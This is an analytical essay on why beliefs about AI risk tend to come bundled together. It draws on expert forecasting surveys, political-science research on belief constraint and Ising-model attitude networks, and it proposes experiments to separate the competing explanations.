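Experts have put numbers on the link between fast progress and danger. In the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran from May to June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, with AI in 2030 still only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, with AI by then matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians:

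| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts thought a catastrophe this century would be about five times as likely if progress is rapid. This is better evidence of how they reason than an ordinary correlation, because they said what they would expect under each condition. However, the scenarios describe how far AI gets by 2030, so they combine timelines with takeoff speed. The figures also don't show how much of the extra danger comes from misaligned AI and how much from people misusing it.

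A fivefold effect is large but too small to explain the disagreement over P(doom). Suppose two people both reason like the median expert, but one gives rapid progress a 90% chance and the other 10%, with slow progress the only alternative. Their estimates for 2100 would be 9.2% and 2.8%. Even if each were certain of a different scenario, they would differ only fivefold, whereas the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration differed more than a hundredfold. The definitions of catastrophe differ, but most of that gap must come from something other than the speed of progress.

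The disagreement is partly about institutions. Optimists and pessimists in the LEAP survey agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale could happen. Governments can act abruptly. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it did so only once they had been released.

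Another result fits badly with a general factor of doom. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Yet the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given much lower extinction risks than the experts. People can apparently think extinction is relatively unlikely and still expect serious accidents.

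### Should a matching set of opinions worry you?

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi thinks that someone who holds the full set, including beliefs that no good argument connects, should doubt herself. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, he discusses American politics, where opinions on apparently unrelated issues go together. In a survey of 406 people that he cites, views on the minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with views on whether the police unfairly target African Americans. A single left–right dimension explained 44% of the variation in answers to nine questions.

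If your side is right about all these issues, the other side must be wrong about all of them. Ignorance can't explain that, because people who know no physics will still get about half the answers right on a hard quiz with two options per question, and their mistakes won't match. To be wrong every time, people would need something that steers them towards falsehood on unrelated subjects, and Joshi doubts that any realistic psychological mechanism does this. He thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything, and that both formed their views in some way that doesn't track the truth. A partisan should therefore become less confident or look at the evidence the other side has been reading.

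Joshi's argument adds nothing to the ordinary reasons for doubt when one principle underlies all of a group's opinions, because the two sides then have only one disagreement. Similarly, an engineer who has the wrong figure for the Moon's gravity will get every calculation for a landing wrong because of that single error.

Dellsén replies in *Interthematic Polarization* that misleading evidence can also make people consistently wrong. Someone who relies on bad news sources will pick up false beliefs on many subjects without any peculiar psychology. He adds that it's often reasonable to trust people less on one subject because you think they are wrong about another. A safety researcher who thinks sceptics have misjudged takeoff has some reason to discount their opinion of governments, since the same bad reasoning or sources may have led to both views. If everyone does this, unrelated beliefs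 become correlated even though nobody has been irrational. This explains how a whole group could be wrong about everything, but it gives neither side a reason to think the other group is the one that's wrong.

Hedden goes further in *The Rational Partisan*, arguing that belonging to a cluster should make you *more* confident that you are right about everything. In his model, some people think for themselves and have a better than even chance of being right on each question, while the rest copy an opinion leader. An independent thinker is more likely to get every answer right than to hold any other particular set of answers, so one cluster forms around the truth. If the chance of being right on each of ten questions is 60%, a random person has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right. If there are two clusters and nothing else indicates which is the true one, someone at the centre of either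 has about a 50% chance.

The same model should make her *less* confident about each question the clusters disagree on, because her chance of being right about it falls from 60% to 50%. That is close to what Joshi wanted. Hedden's independent thinkers also wouldn't cluster much on four questions. With the same 60% accuracy, 13% of them would be right about all four, and about 9% would hold each of the four combinations with one mistake. If most people in a survey held either all the pessimistic views or all the optimistic ones, independent thinking of this kind couldn't be the main reason.

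How far this applies to AI depends on what counts as unrelated. Joshi calls two issues orthogonal if a position on one doesn't commit you to a position on the other, and all four AI beliefs are orthogonal by that standard. Hedden objects that this is too loose, and proposes that two beliefs are unrelated only if, on the direct evidence, the truth of one wouldn't change the probability of the other. Takeoff speed, goal-directedness and alignment difficulty are related by this stricter test. A person who is wrong about whether AI ability will jump suddenly could easily be wrong about all three as a result.

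Joshi's challenge therefore has little force against someone who is pessimistic only about the technology. It applies more to someone who also thinks that institutions would fail however slowly AI developed, that no accident would ever change anyone's mind, and that narrow AI will never matter. That person needs a separate argument for each of these beliefs, or a good explanation of why their opponents would be wrong about all of them.

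## What holds political belief systems together, and does it apply here?

Political scientists have tried since the 1960s to explain a similar pattern, in which a person's opinion on housing policy helps predict their opinion on foreign aid. Converse (1964) argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that the reasons are mostly social, and that people learn from others which opinions belong together, often without learning why.

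He used *constraint* to mean the degree to which one opinion predicts another. He also used the word for how likely a change in one of a person's beliefs is to force a compensating change in another.

### Three sources of constraint

Logic is the weakest source, in Converse's view. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less and improve its budget balance. But Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes. A logical link constrains people only if they think about both beliefs together. Converse describes an experiment by McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, yet the students' answers were more consistent when they filled it in again a week later. (Panels that question AI experts repeatedly, as LEAP does, could tighten the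 bundle a little just by asking.)

Psychological constraint comes from a few broad principles, such as "survival of the fittest", that seem to justify many specific opinions. People who hold such a system usually feel that its parts follow from one another, but other people have combined the same parts differently. The Shakers, for example, lived plainly and withdrew from the world much like the Amish, but unlike them loved labour-saving technology and built an early washing machine.

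Social constraint can arise because people in similar positions have similar interests and information, or because a very small number of people work out a belief system and everyone else receives it as a package. Converse thought that knowledge of "what goes with what" spreads much more easily than knowledge of why. Most Americans knew that communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. Similarly, a newcomer to AI safety could learn that people who expect a fast takeoff tend to distrust governments, then adopt both views without knowing an argument that connects them.

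### Candidates and voters

Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public. Both groups answered similar questions about four domestic issues and three foreign ones. The table gives the average strength of the correlations, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. (He used a rank-based measure, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable with ordinary correlations.)

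| | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Some of the public's correlations had the opposite sign from the candidates'. Candidates who supported federal aid to education were also more likely to support American involvement abroad (0.35), but members of the public who supported it were less likely to (−0.17). Someone who used the candidates' correlation to predict the public's opinions would have done worse here than someone who assumed no correlation.

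Few voters seem to have organised their opinions along an abstract scale, such as liberal to conservative, as politicians did. Only 2.5% of Americans relied on such a scale when they explained what they thought of the parties and candidates, and another 9% mentioned one without depending on it much. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working people, yet felt strongly that private business should run housing and electric power.

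Parties tend to nominate people who agree with most of the party's positions, so a sample of nominees leaves out many people with mixed views. This may explain some of the gap between candidates and voters. But Converse expected to find the same pattern in groups that parties don't select, such as newspaper editors and political writers.

### Was the public just answering badly?

The main objection to Converse is that survey answers are noisy. People misread questions, or choose between "agree" and "strongly agree" almost at random, and this noise lowers the correlations. If an answer's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences of opinion, then

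measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one answer × reliability of the other)

Noise in people's answers can greatly reduce a measured correlation. Suppose opinions on domestic issues have a true correlation of 0.53 among both candidates and the public, and candidates answer without any noise. If the public's answers have a reliability of 0.45, the public's measured correlation will be 0.53 × 0.45, or about 0.24. Converse found 0.23, so noise could explain nearly the whole difference between the two groups.

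A reliability of 0.45 is plausible. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) reports that average correlation between people's answers to the same economic question in two interviews, across six comparisons from American and British surveys. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) showed that averaging many questions on the same broad subject removes much of the noise, and that the public's opinions then look stable and well structured.

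But the correlation between two interviews measures noise only if people's opinions stayed the same in between. Freeder, Lenz and Turney think many people's opinions did change. They used surveys that asked people for their own position on each issue and where the parties or candidates stood. Averaging four economic questions raised the typical correlation between interviews from 0.45 to 0.62. After averaging, the correlation was 0.82 among people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.34 among those who got none right. If badly worded questions were the main problem, averaging should have made both groups' opinions look stable.

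Perhaps the first group answers surveys more carefully. Freeder and colleagues checked this by comparing each person's answers on different issues. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she knew where the parties stood on it. This is fairly good evidence that knowing what goes with what is linked to having stable opinions, although it doesn't show which causes which. It also concerns stability over time, so we can't use it to estimate how strongly the public's opinions on different issues would correlate without the noise.

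Researchers still disagree about how stable people's political preferences are. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which uses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, reports that people at every level of political sophistication have stable preferences and that ideological thinking has increased. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* attributes a large part of the instability in survey answers to randomness in human behaviour itself.

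Surveys on AI risk that ask one question per belief therefore probably understate how strongly the beliefs are correlated. They may understate it most for people who have hardly thought about the subject. Experts' beliefs could then appear more strongly correlated than the public's only because experts answer more consistently. Asking three or four questions about each belief would help to show whether the difference is real.

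### A better label without tighter opinions

American politics has become more hostile since Converse's time, but the public's opinions became only slightly more constrained between 1972 and 2004. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) tracked 47 issues in national election surveys over that period. The correlation between an issue and party identification averaged 0.17 and rose by 0.05 per decade. The correlation between two issues averaged 0.15 and rose by only 0.02 per decade.

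They conclude that the parties moved apart, which made it easier for voters to pick the one that fitted their existing opinions. Voters' opinions on different issues hardly lined up with each other. In 2004, 85% of self-described Republicans didn't call themselves conservative or took a nonconservative position on at least one of abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

Party can become a better guide to every opinion while the opinions stay almost unrelated to each other. For example, if two opinions each correlate at 0.25 with party, and nothing else connects them, they correlate with each other at only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. Similarly, knowing that someone calls herself a "doomer" might help to predict her views on AI takeoff, goals, alignment and institutions, even if those views only weakly predicted one another.

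People who were interested in politics had more constrained opinions than everyone else, as Converse would have expected. Their opinions on civil rights and moral issues also aligned with their party faster. Political activists had more constrained opinions too, but their opinions changed at about the same rate as other people's. Baldassarri and Gelman suggest that the changes had more to do with how people think about politics than with taking part in it.

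### Opinions as a network

Average correlations don't show which belief, if any, holds the others together. In *Belief Network Analysis*, Boutyline and Vaisey (2017) looked for such a belief by turning answers to an American election survey from 2000 into a network. Each opinion is a node, and the more strongly two opinions correlate, the stronger the link between them. These links are correlations across people, so they don't show that any individual feels the two opinions are connected.

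A belief is central, roughly, if many of the strongest routes between other beliefs run through it. The central belief in this network was whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. This counted against the linguist George Lakoff's well-known theory that Americans derive their politics from ideas about whether parents should be strict or nurturing.

DellaPosta (2020), in *Pluralistic Collapse*, used the same approach to ask whether political divisions had spread to new subjects. Earlier researchers had mostly selected political questions and checked whether the correlations between them grew. DellaPosta thought polarization might also spread like an oil spill, gradually reaching opinions nobody used to consider political.

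He took 219 questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and built a network of them for each survey year from 1972 to 2016. Most pairs of questions didn't appear together every year, so he estimated the missing correlations from their long-term trends. An algorithm then grouped questions that correlated more strongly with each other than with the rest. In 1972, the two largest groups contained 54% of the questions. By 2016 they contained 69%, and the additions included questions about whether astrology is scientific, whether most people can be trusted and whether old people should live with their children.

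The evidence for an oil spill is suggestive at best. When DellaPosta repeated the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of the respondents, the growth of the two largest groups fell just short of statistical significance. The questions did divide more clearly into groups, by about 12% on a standard measure. After he adjusted for party and ideology, that increase was about 10% and only marginally significant, and the average correlation between opinions fell slightly.

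### Three predictions about AI risk

If opinions on AI risk work like political opinions, they should correlate strongly among people immersed in the debate and weakly among everyone else. A central belief should also organise the rest.

The survey results fit the difference between groups only loosely. In Bensinger's survey of people working on long-term AI risk, answers to the two risk questions correlated strongly. Correlations were weak or absent in Heninger's check and in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which both covered AI researchers in general. But the surveys used different questions, and Bensinger's two overlapped so much that the answers would probably correlate in any group. Nobody has made Converse's comparison for the four beliefs, which would mean asking people inside and outside the debate the same questions.

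A survey of safety researchers alone could find weak correlations simply because it left out the sceptics. Converse's candidates, by contrast, came from both parties. A good sample would include people on both sides who have thought about AI risk for years, but the organisers would have to recruit them without looking at their opinions, unlike in the adversarial collaboration.

Researchers could also use Freeder and colleagues' method: ask people what a typical safety researcher and a typical sceptic think about each of the four beliefs, then check whether those who answer correctly hold beliefs that line up more consistently with one side. Asking them to explain how the beliefs are connected would show whether they have learned the arguments or only which beliefs go together.

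P(doom) is the obvious candidate for the central belief, and a network analysis might well put it in the middle, but that could be just because people calculate it from the other beliefs. Suppose the four beliefs are unrelated across people, and each person's log-odds of doom are the sum of four equally important terms, one for each belief. Each belief then has a correlation of 0.5 with the log-odds of doom, even though the four beliefs don't correlate with each other.

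The table compares this with a case where a general feeling of doom shapes all four beliefs and correlates at 0.5 with each.

| Correlation | A feeling shapes the beliefs | P(doom) adds them up |
|---|---|---|
| Each belief with the central node | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any two beliefs | 0.25 | 0 |
| Any two beliefs, among people who match on the central node | 0 | −0.33 |

The last correlation is negative because, among people with the same total, anyone who is more worried about takeoff must be less worried about something else. So researchers who find P(doom) at the centre of a network should check how the other correlations change among people with similar estimates. In practice, both processes may operate at once, and the result could fall anywhere between these two cases.

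Field's network of five statements is too small to identify a central belief. Other candidates include scepticism about technology and general aversion to risk, which helped to explain American adults' attitudes in *What governs attitudes towards AI*.

### Where politics is a poor guide

Converse could give logic a small role because the issues he studied have few logical connections. Supporting federal housing, for example, doesn't commit anyone to a view on military aid. Some beliefs about AI are more closely connected logically, so a person who studies the subject could come to hold more of them even if she never learned what other people think.

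High constraint among informed people is therefore weaker evidence in the AI debate than in politics that they learned their beliefs as a package. The best place to look for such learning is in pairs of beliefs that the arguments give little reason to link, such as beliefs about goal-directedness and institutional competence. If these two beliefs correlate much more strongly among people immersed in the debate than among others, even when both groups answer equally reliably and agree about takeoff speed, then the immersed group has probably learned that the beliefs go together.

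Events can also contradict a forecast more directly than they can contradict a preference. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 will turn out to be right or wrong by then, whereas no economic statistic can refute a wish for lower taxes. Over time, this should weaken the links between opinions that people hold together only out of habit. For AI risk this will happen slowly, because most of the important forecasts won't be settled for years.

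The AI debate also has no equivalent of political parties. American voters can learn which opinions go together from two parties that take positions on nearly everything and compete in every election. People interested in AI risk learn from research groups and prominent writers who disagree with one another, as Ngo's five clusters of alignment researchers illustrate. Studies of expert opinion on AI have mostly compared professions and research communities, with little attention to party affiliation.

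Party could become more important to opinions on AI risk, especially among the public. Baldassarri and Gelman found almost no relationship between party and opinions on moral issues in the early 1970s. The correlation then grew by 0.08 per decade, twice as fast as for economic issues. Opinions on federal environmental spending depend partly on scientific forecasts, yet their correlation with party had one of the steepest increases of all 47 issues. So AI risk won't necessarily stay out of party politics just because it involves factual questions.

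Parties are more likely to take positions on regulation than on takeoff speed or the inner workings of neural networks. If AI became a partisan issue, party would probably first predict opinions about what governments should do. This might even weaken the link between those opinions and beliefs about the technology. Voters may trust the government to handle AI when their own party is in power and distrust it after losing an election, but an election gives them no reason to change their minds about how hard alignment is. A poll showing that Democrats and Republicans worry about AI equally would not reveal this, because they could still disagree about whom to trust.

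## How can pressure for consistency split opinion in two?

People can end up with matching beliefs without copying them from a party or a community. If someone feels that a fast takeoff and hard alignment go together, pressure to be consistent will push her to accept both or reject both. Enough of this pressure could split a population in two.

*Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) turned this old idea from psychology into a mathematical model, the Causal Attitude Network. Its mathematics comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up.

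### How the model works

Each belief has a value x, which is +1 if the person accepts the belief and −1 if she rejects it. A link w joins two beliefs. It is positive if she feels that they support each other and negative if she feels that they conflict, and its size shows how strongly she feels this. Each belief also has an outside push t, which is positive if evidence, habit or temperament favours accepting the belief whatever she thinks about the others. The model combines all of these into a single number, the energy, which is high when the beliefs fit together badly:

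H = −Σ tᵢxᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The second sum counts each pair of beliefs once. The product xᵢxⱼ is +1 if the two values match and −1 if they differ, so a positive link lowers the energy when she accepts or rejects both beliefs and raises it when she accepts only one.

People tend towards patterns with low energy, but not perfectly. The probability of finding someone in a particular pattern is

P(pattern) = e^(−βH) / Z

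where Z is the sum of e^(−βH) over all possible patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β stands for attention. The 2016 model had no such term, which amounts to setting β at 1. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *The Attitudinal Entropy (AE) Framework as a General Theory of Individual Attitudes*, added the idea that thinking about a subject reduces the inconsistency in a person's attitude to it. If β is 0, every pattern is equally likely. The higher β is, the rarer the inconsistent patterns become.

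The 2016 paper describes a voter who thinks that Barack Obama is competent, intelligent and a good leader. Each link is 0.5 and each push is 0.3 until a critic's argument lowers the push on "competent" to −0.3. The formula then gives a 44% chance that the voter accepts all three beliefs, a 24% chance that he rejects all three, and an 11% chance that he rejects "competent" and keeps the other two. So the argument is more likely to change his whole opinion than just the belief it was about.

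Stronger links make the argument less likely to persuade the voter to reject "competent", but if it does, he is more likely to reject the other two as well. With links of 0.1, he has a 62% chance of rejecting "competent" and, if he does, an 18% chance of also rejecting the other two. With links of 1, these chances are 38% and 89%.

### Four beliefs about AI

The same formulas work for the four beliefs in the AI bundle. Let +1 be the pessimistic answer to each: takeoff will be fast, AI will have its own goals, alignment is hard, and institutions will respond badly. Suppose that all six links equal 1 and there is no outside push. There are 16 possible patterns, with only three different energies:

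- All four beliefs match (2 patterns). All six pairs agree, so H = −6.
- One belief differs from the other three (8 patterns). Three pairs agree and three disagree, so H = 0.
- Two beliefs are pessimistic and two optimistic (6 patterns). Two pairs agree and four disagree, so H = 2.

Raising attention from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the combined probability of the two fully matching patterns from 22% to 80%. At 0.1, each matching pattern has a weight of e^0.6, or 1.82, each pattern with one exception has a weight of 1, and each even split has a weight of e^−0.2, or 0.82. The total is 2 × 1.82 + 8 × 1 + 6 × 0.82 = 16.56, and the matching patterns make up 3.64 of it. At 0.5, the three weights are 20.1, 1 and 0.37.

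| Number of pessimistic beliefs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 0 | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| Attention 0.1 | 11% | 24% | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Attention 0.5 | 40% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 40% |

When the pressure for consistency is 0.1, the middle is the most common position, and any two beliefs correlate at only 0.12. At 0.5, the distribution has two peaks with a deep gap between them, and the correlation is 0.78. The second population differs from the first only in having thought about the subject more, since both have seen the same evidence and link the beliefs in the same way. The gap is in the beliefs themselves, unlike the two peaks that can appear when people combine several beliefs into one P(doom).

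The percentages can describe many people at one moment or one person over a long time. In *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change*, Dalege and van der Does (2022) give the chance that a person changes a belief when she reconsiders it as 1/(1 + e^(βΔH)), where β is her attention and ΔH is how much the change would raise the energy. For someone with four matching beliefs, changing one raises the energy by 6, so she would change it 35% of the time at an attention of 0.1 but only 5% of the time at 0.5. At 0.5, she will probably keep all four beliefs for a long time.

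Pressure for consistency can also produce more than two camps. Dalege and colleagues think attitudes form clusters, with strong links inside each cluster and weaker ones between them, because people want their attitudes to be accurate as well as consistent. Suppose the link between takeoff and goals and the link between alignment and institutions are both 3, and the other four links are 0.1. At an attention of 0.5, 54% of people then hold four matching beliefs, but 36% are pessimistic about one pair and optimistic about the other. This gives four groups, two of which hold views that hardly anyone holds when all the links are equal.

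The model also leaves out degrees of belief. It can't represent a forecaster who sees a 50% chance that alignment is hard, because she must either accept or reject that belief. Dalege and van der Does instead let each belief take any value between −1 and 1.

### Sudden jumps

Attention also affects how people respond to new evidence. Van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp (2020), in *The polarization within and across individuals*, proposed the hierarchical Ising opinion model, in which each person has a network of beliefs and also influences other people. To keep this manageable, they replaced each person's network with a single overall opinion, whose behaviour they approximated with a shape that mathematicians call a cusp. A simple equation for a cusp is

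dx/dt = h + ax − x³

Here x is the person's opinion, from reassured (negative) to alarmed (positive), and dx/dt is how fast it is changing. Her evidence is h, which is positive when the evidence is alarming. The number a rises with her attention and is negative when her attention is low.

Her opinion settles where the right-hand side is zero. If a is negative, the term ax pulls her opinion back towards neutral, and it can settle at only one value for any given evidence. If a is positive, ax pushes her opinion further in the direction it already leans, until −x³ stops it. Her opinion can then settle at either of two values if h is between −2(a/3)^1.5 and 2(a/3)^1.5. When a is 3, this range runs from −2 to 2.

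The table shows where opinion settles as the evidence slowly changes. The value of a is 3 in the high-attention columns and −1 in the low-attention column.

| Evidence (h) | Low attention | High attention, evidence getting more reassuring | High attention, evidence getting more alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.21 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.88 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| −1 | −0.68 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
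| −3 | −1.21 | −2.10 | −2.10 |

The person who pays little attention changes her mind gradually, and the same evidence always leads her to the same opinion. The attentive person stays alarmed even when the evidence becomes neutral or mildly reassuring. Once the evidence falls below −2, her opinion suddenly drops. Returning to neutral evidence won't make her alarmed again, because the evidence now has to rise above 2.

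This is called *hysteresis*, which means that reversing a view takes more evidence than forming it did. In the four-belief network, each belief in a fully pessimistic set is linked to three others that match it, with a total strength of 3. A very attentive person therefore won't give up any of them until the evidence against it is stronger than 3. But if she starts with two pessimistic beliefs and two optimistic ones, each belief conflicts with two others and matches only one. Weak evidence can then tip her towards one side, and she will need much stronger evidence to leave it.

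Under pressure for consistency, two careful people could read all the same papers about AI and reach opposite conclusions because they read them in a different order. Someone who weighs evidence properly, by contrast, should reach the same estimate whatever order it came in.

People who follow a subject closely are the hardest to persuade, but getting someone to listen usually means getting them to pay more attention to the subject. *Unfreezing attitudes* concludes that persuasion should change a person's information without increasing their attention, which would be hard to do in a debate about human extinction.

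### What the tests found

People who care more about a subject seem to have more tightly connected attitudes. In *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) used surveys from the American presidential elections of 1980 to 2012. They divided respondents into three groups by their interest in the campaign, then estimated each group's network of beliefs and feelings about both main candidates. The most interested group had a more connected network than average in all 18 comparisons, and the least interested group had a less connected network than average in 17.

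The model predicts this, but there are other possible explanations. Like Converse's voters, less interested people may just answer more carelessly, or know less about which opinions go together.

Dalege and van der Does ran a better test by following people over time. They surveyed 979 Americans, all at least slightly unsure that genetically modified (GM) food or childhood vaccines were safe. The participants answered questions about moral concerns, such as whether the technology benefits children, and about what doctors, scientists, family and friends think of its safety. They answered once at the start, twice about 20 days later and once more about 10 days after that. Between the two middle rounds, most of them read a message explaining that scientists consider the technology safe.

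Dalege and van der Does measured how badly a person's beliefs fitted together by taking the difference between her answers on each pair of beliefs, multiplying it by the strength of the link between those beliefs, and adding up the results. They call this total network dissonance. They estimated the links from correlations across the whole sample, after controlling for the other beliefs.

People with more dissonance tended to change their beliefs more, but the effect was small. Between the two middle rounds, the correlation between dissonance and change was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people changed. Over the next 10 days it was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2%. Average dissonance fell between the two middle rounds, then stayed about the same.

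Knowing the links helped a little. When Dalege and van der Does treated all the links as equal, the correlation for the middle rounds fell from 0.22 to 0.16 (in an analysis that didn't separate the experimental groups). Over the following 10 days, the two versions predicted the average change in a person's beliefs about equally well.

Careless answers could produce some of this result. If someone ticks the wrong box, that answer will clash with her others and raise her dissonance. She probably won't make the same mistake next time, so she will also seem to have changed her mind. In the middle rounds, dissonance predicted change just as well among people who hadn't read any message, which careless answers would explain as well as the model does.

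The direction of the changes is harder to explain by carelessness. Among participants who read a message, those with high dissonance who already disliked GM food tended to dislike it more afterwards, and those who already liked it tended to like it more. Random mistakes, by contrast, should make extreme answers move back towards the middle. For vaccines, the pattern was clear only among people who started out negative. This analysis was exploratory, but it is the closest the study comes to showing opinion splitting in two.

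The study provides less evidence about attention, because Dalege and van der Does didn't measure it. They inferred it from how strongly the whole group's answers correlated, which increased sharply between the first and second rounds. Participants' reported unease also correlated only weakly with dissonance, from 0.06 to 0.20. Dalege and van der Does attribute this to their questions, which seem to have measured how much people liked the technology.

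Larger studies have given mixed results on whether attention makes opinions more extreme. In *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?*, Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues (2025) analysed five representative surveys covering 79 countries. They found that involvement in a subject was associated with more extreme attitudes. Opinions on COVID-19 vaccines fitted the predictions of the hierarchical model, but for general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union, involvement either made no difference or was associated with patterns that contradicted the model. AI risk may be more like vaccines, since it is a specific subject, but the model fitted only one of the three topics, so this is weak evidence that it applies to AI risk.

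In *An Analysis of the Scientific Status and Limitations of The Attitudinal Entropy Framework*, Van Dessel, De Houwer and colleagues tested two of the theory's predictions with answers from about 156,000 people on 190 topics. On topics that people thought about more often, their scores on a timed attitude test were slightly more consistent, as the theory predicts. But the feelings people reported on reflection were less extreme than their gut feelings, and the theory predicts the opposite. I wouldn't treat this as a refutation, because the difference was tiny and both kinds of feelings were self-reported, but it does suggest that reflection sometimes moderates people's feelings.

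They also object that the model ignores the content of beliefs. In one experiment they cite, participants learned many good things about a man, but also that he had molested a child, and they came to dislike him. Adding up positive and negative beliefs wouldn't predict that unless the modeller already knew which belief mattered most. Similarly, a proof that a particular alignment method works could outweigh a dozen vaguely worrying beliefs, and someone who changed her mind because of it would be reasoning well.

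Some of the support for these models comes from simulations. Brandt and Sleegers (2021) built an Ising model of political attitudes and identities that reproduced several known findings about belief systems. This shows that one mechanism could explain them all, but reproducing known findings is a weaker test than predicting who will change their mind. Later work has mostly extended the models. The Networks of Beliefs theory of Dalege, Galesic and Olsson adds what a person thinks other people believe, and *The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* lets the links change with experience. In a model like LIAM, someone who reads about fast takeoff and hard alignment in the same week might come to see them as connected.

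The tests support a modest pressure towards consistency, but none of them followed individuals closely enough to catch a sudden jump or hysteresis. The AI studies don't show an empty middle, even among people who pay close attention. Experts' forecasts of progress in mathematics and their estimates of extinction risk both looked more like a continuum, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration didn't become more extreme as a group over eight weeks of argument. But none of these studies measured all four beliefs, so they can't rule out an empty middle when the four are taken together.

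### Three explanations for the same answers

Even a survey that found a clear gap couldn't show that consistency pressure had caused it. Kruis and Maris proved in *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) that a network of beliefs, a set of latent variables and a biased sample can all produce exactly the same answers.

The four-belief example shows how this works. Let S be the sum of the four values. The six products xᵢxⱼ add up to (S² − 4)/2, so the probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(βS²/2). A standard identity then rewrites the square:

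e^(βS²/2) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−θ²/2) e^(√β θS) dθ

The right-hand side averages over a new variable, θ. Because S is a sum, e^(√β θS) is a product with a separate factor for each belief, so the four beliefs are independent among people with the same θ. This makes θ a latent variable, which we could call a general feeling of doom. A person with a given θ accepts each pessimistic belief with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2√β θ)), without any belief affecting another.

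When attention is 0.1, the distribution of the feeling has a single peak at neutral. When attention is 0.5, it has two peaks. People at one peak give the pessimistic answer to each question 98% of the time, and people at the other do so 2% of the time. A survey in which 80% of people held matching sets of answers would fit this model as well as it fits four linked beliefs.

The sample could also explain this result. Suppose the four beliefs are as unrelated as four coin tosses, but people with a matching set are more likely to join the debate and get surveyed. If they were 20 times as likely to take part as people with one exception, and 55 times as likely as people with an even split, the survey would again find 80% with matching sets. Differences that large seem unlikely in an ordinary survey, but smaller ones are quite plausible, since someone with a clear overall view of AI risk has more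 reason to write about it or answer a questionnaire.

When the links between beliefs are unequal, the equivalent model may need several latent variables instead of one. Spearman's test could therefore provide evidence against a single general feeling of doom, but it couldn't show that the beliefs influence each other directly. Psychologists have had the same argument about intelligence. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, correlations between test scores could come from one general ability or from skills that help each other develop.

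This limits what a network diagram can show. In *Nuclear energy acceptance in Poland*, Smolinski, Januszewicz and colleagues (2024) built an Ising network from one survey of 338 people and found that political ideology was central to respondents' acceptance of energy sources. They recommended tailoring messages to people's values. That may be good advice, but a single survey can't show whether changing one belief would change any of the others. A similar diagram of beliefs about AI would have the same problem.

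Camps can also form without any links between beliefs. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (Pham, Redner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which each person has just one opinion, which can be left, right or centre. People on the left or right win over centrists more easily than centrists win them over, but they sometimes lose interest and return to the centre. With one plausible-looking choice of rates for these changes, only a quarter of people are in the centre in the long run.

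### How to tell them apart for AI

The explanations predict different effects from changing one belief. In the four-belief network, half the population is pessimistic about alignment. Suppose new evidence convinced everyone that takeoff would be slow, and they had time to adjust their other beliefs.

| | Still pessimistic about alignment |
|---|---|
| Linked beliefs, attention 0.5 | 11% |
| Linked beliefs, attention 0.1 | 44% |
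| General feeling of doom, unaffected by the news | 50% |
| Unrelated beliefs in a biased sample | 50% |

Good reasoning also links takeoff speed to alignment difficulty, so a real experiment should use two beliefs with no clear argument connecting them, such as goal-directedness and institutional competence. Researchers could give a random half of participants good evidence that a common training method doesn't lead AI systems to form their own goals. A few weeks later, they would ask everyone how well governments are likely to enforce safety rules.

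If the first group became more hopeful about governments, logic would be unlikely to explain the change, but the good news about AI might just have put people in a better mood. To check this, a third group could read equally good news about something unrelated, such as the eradication of a disease. The researchers could also ask some participants to write about how their beliefs on AI fit together. If consistency pressure causes the change, it should spread further through these participants' beliefs, because they have paid more attention to the links between them.

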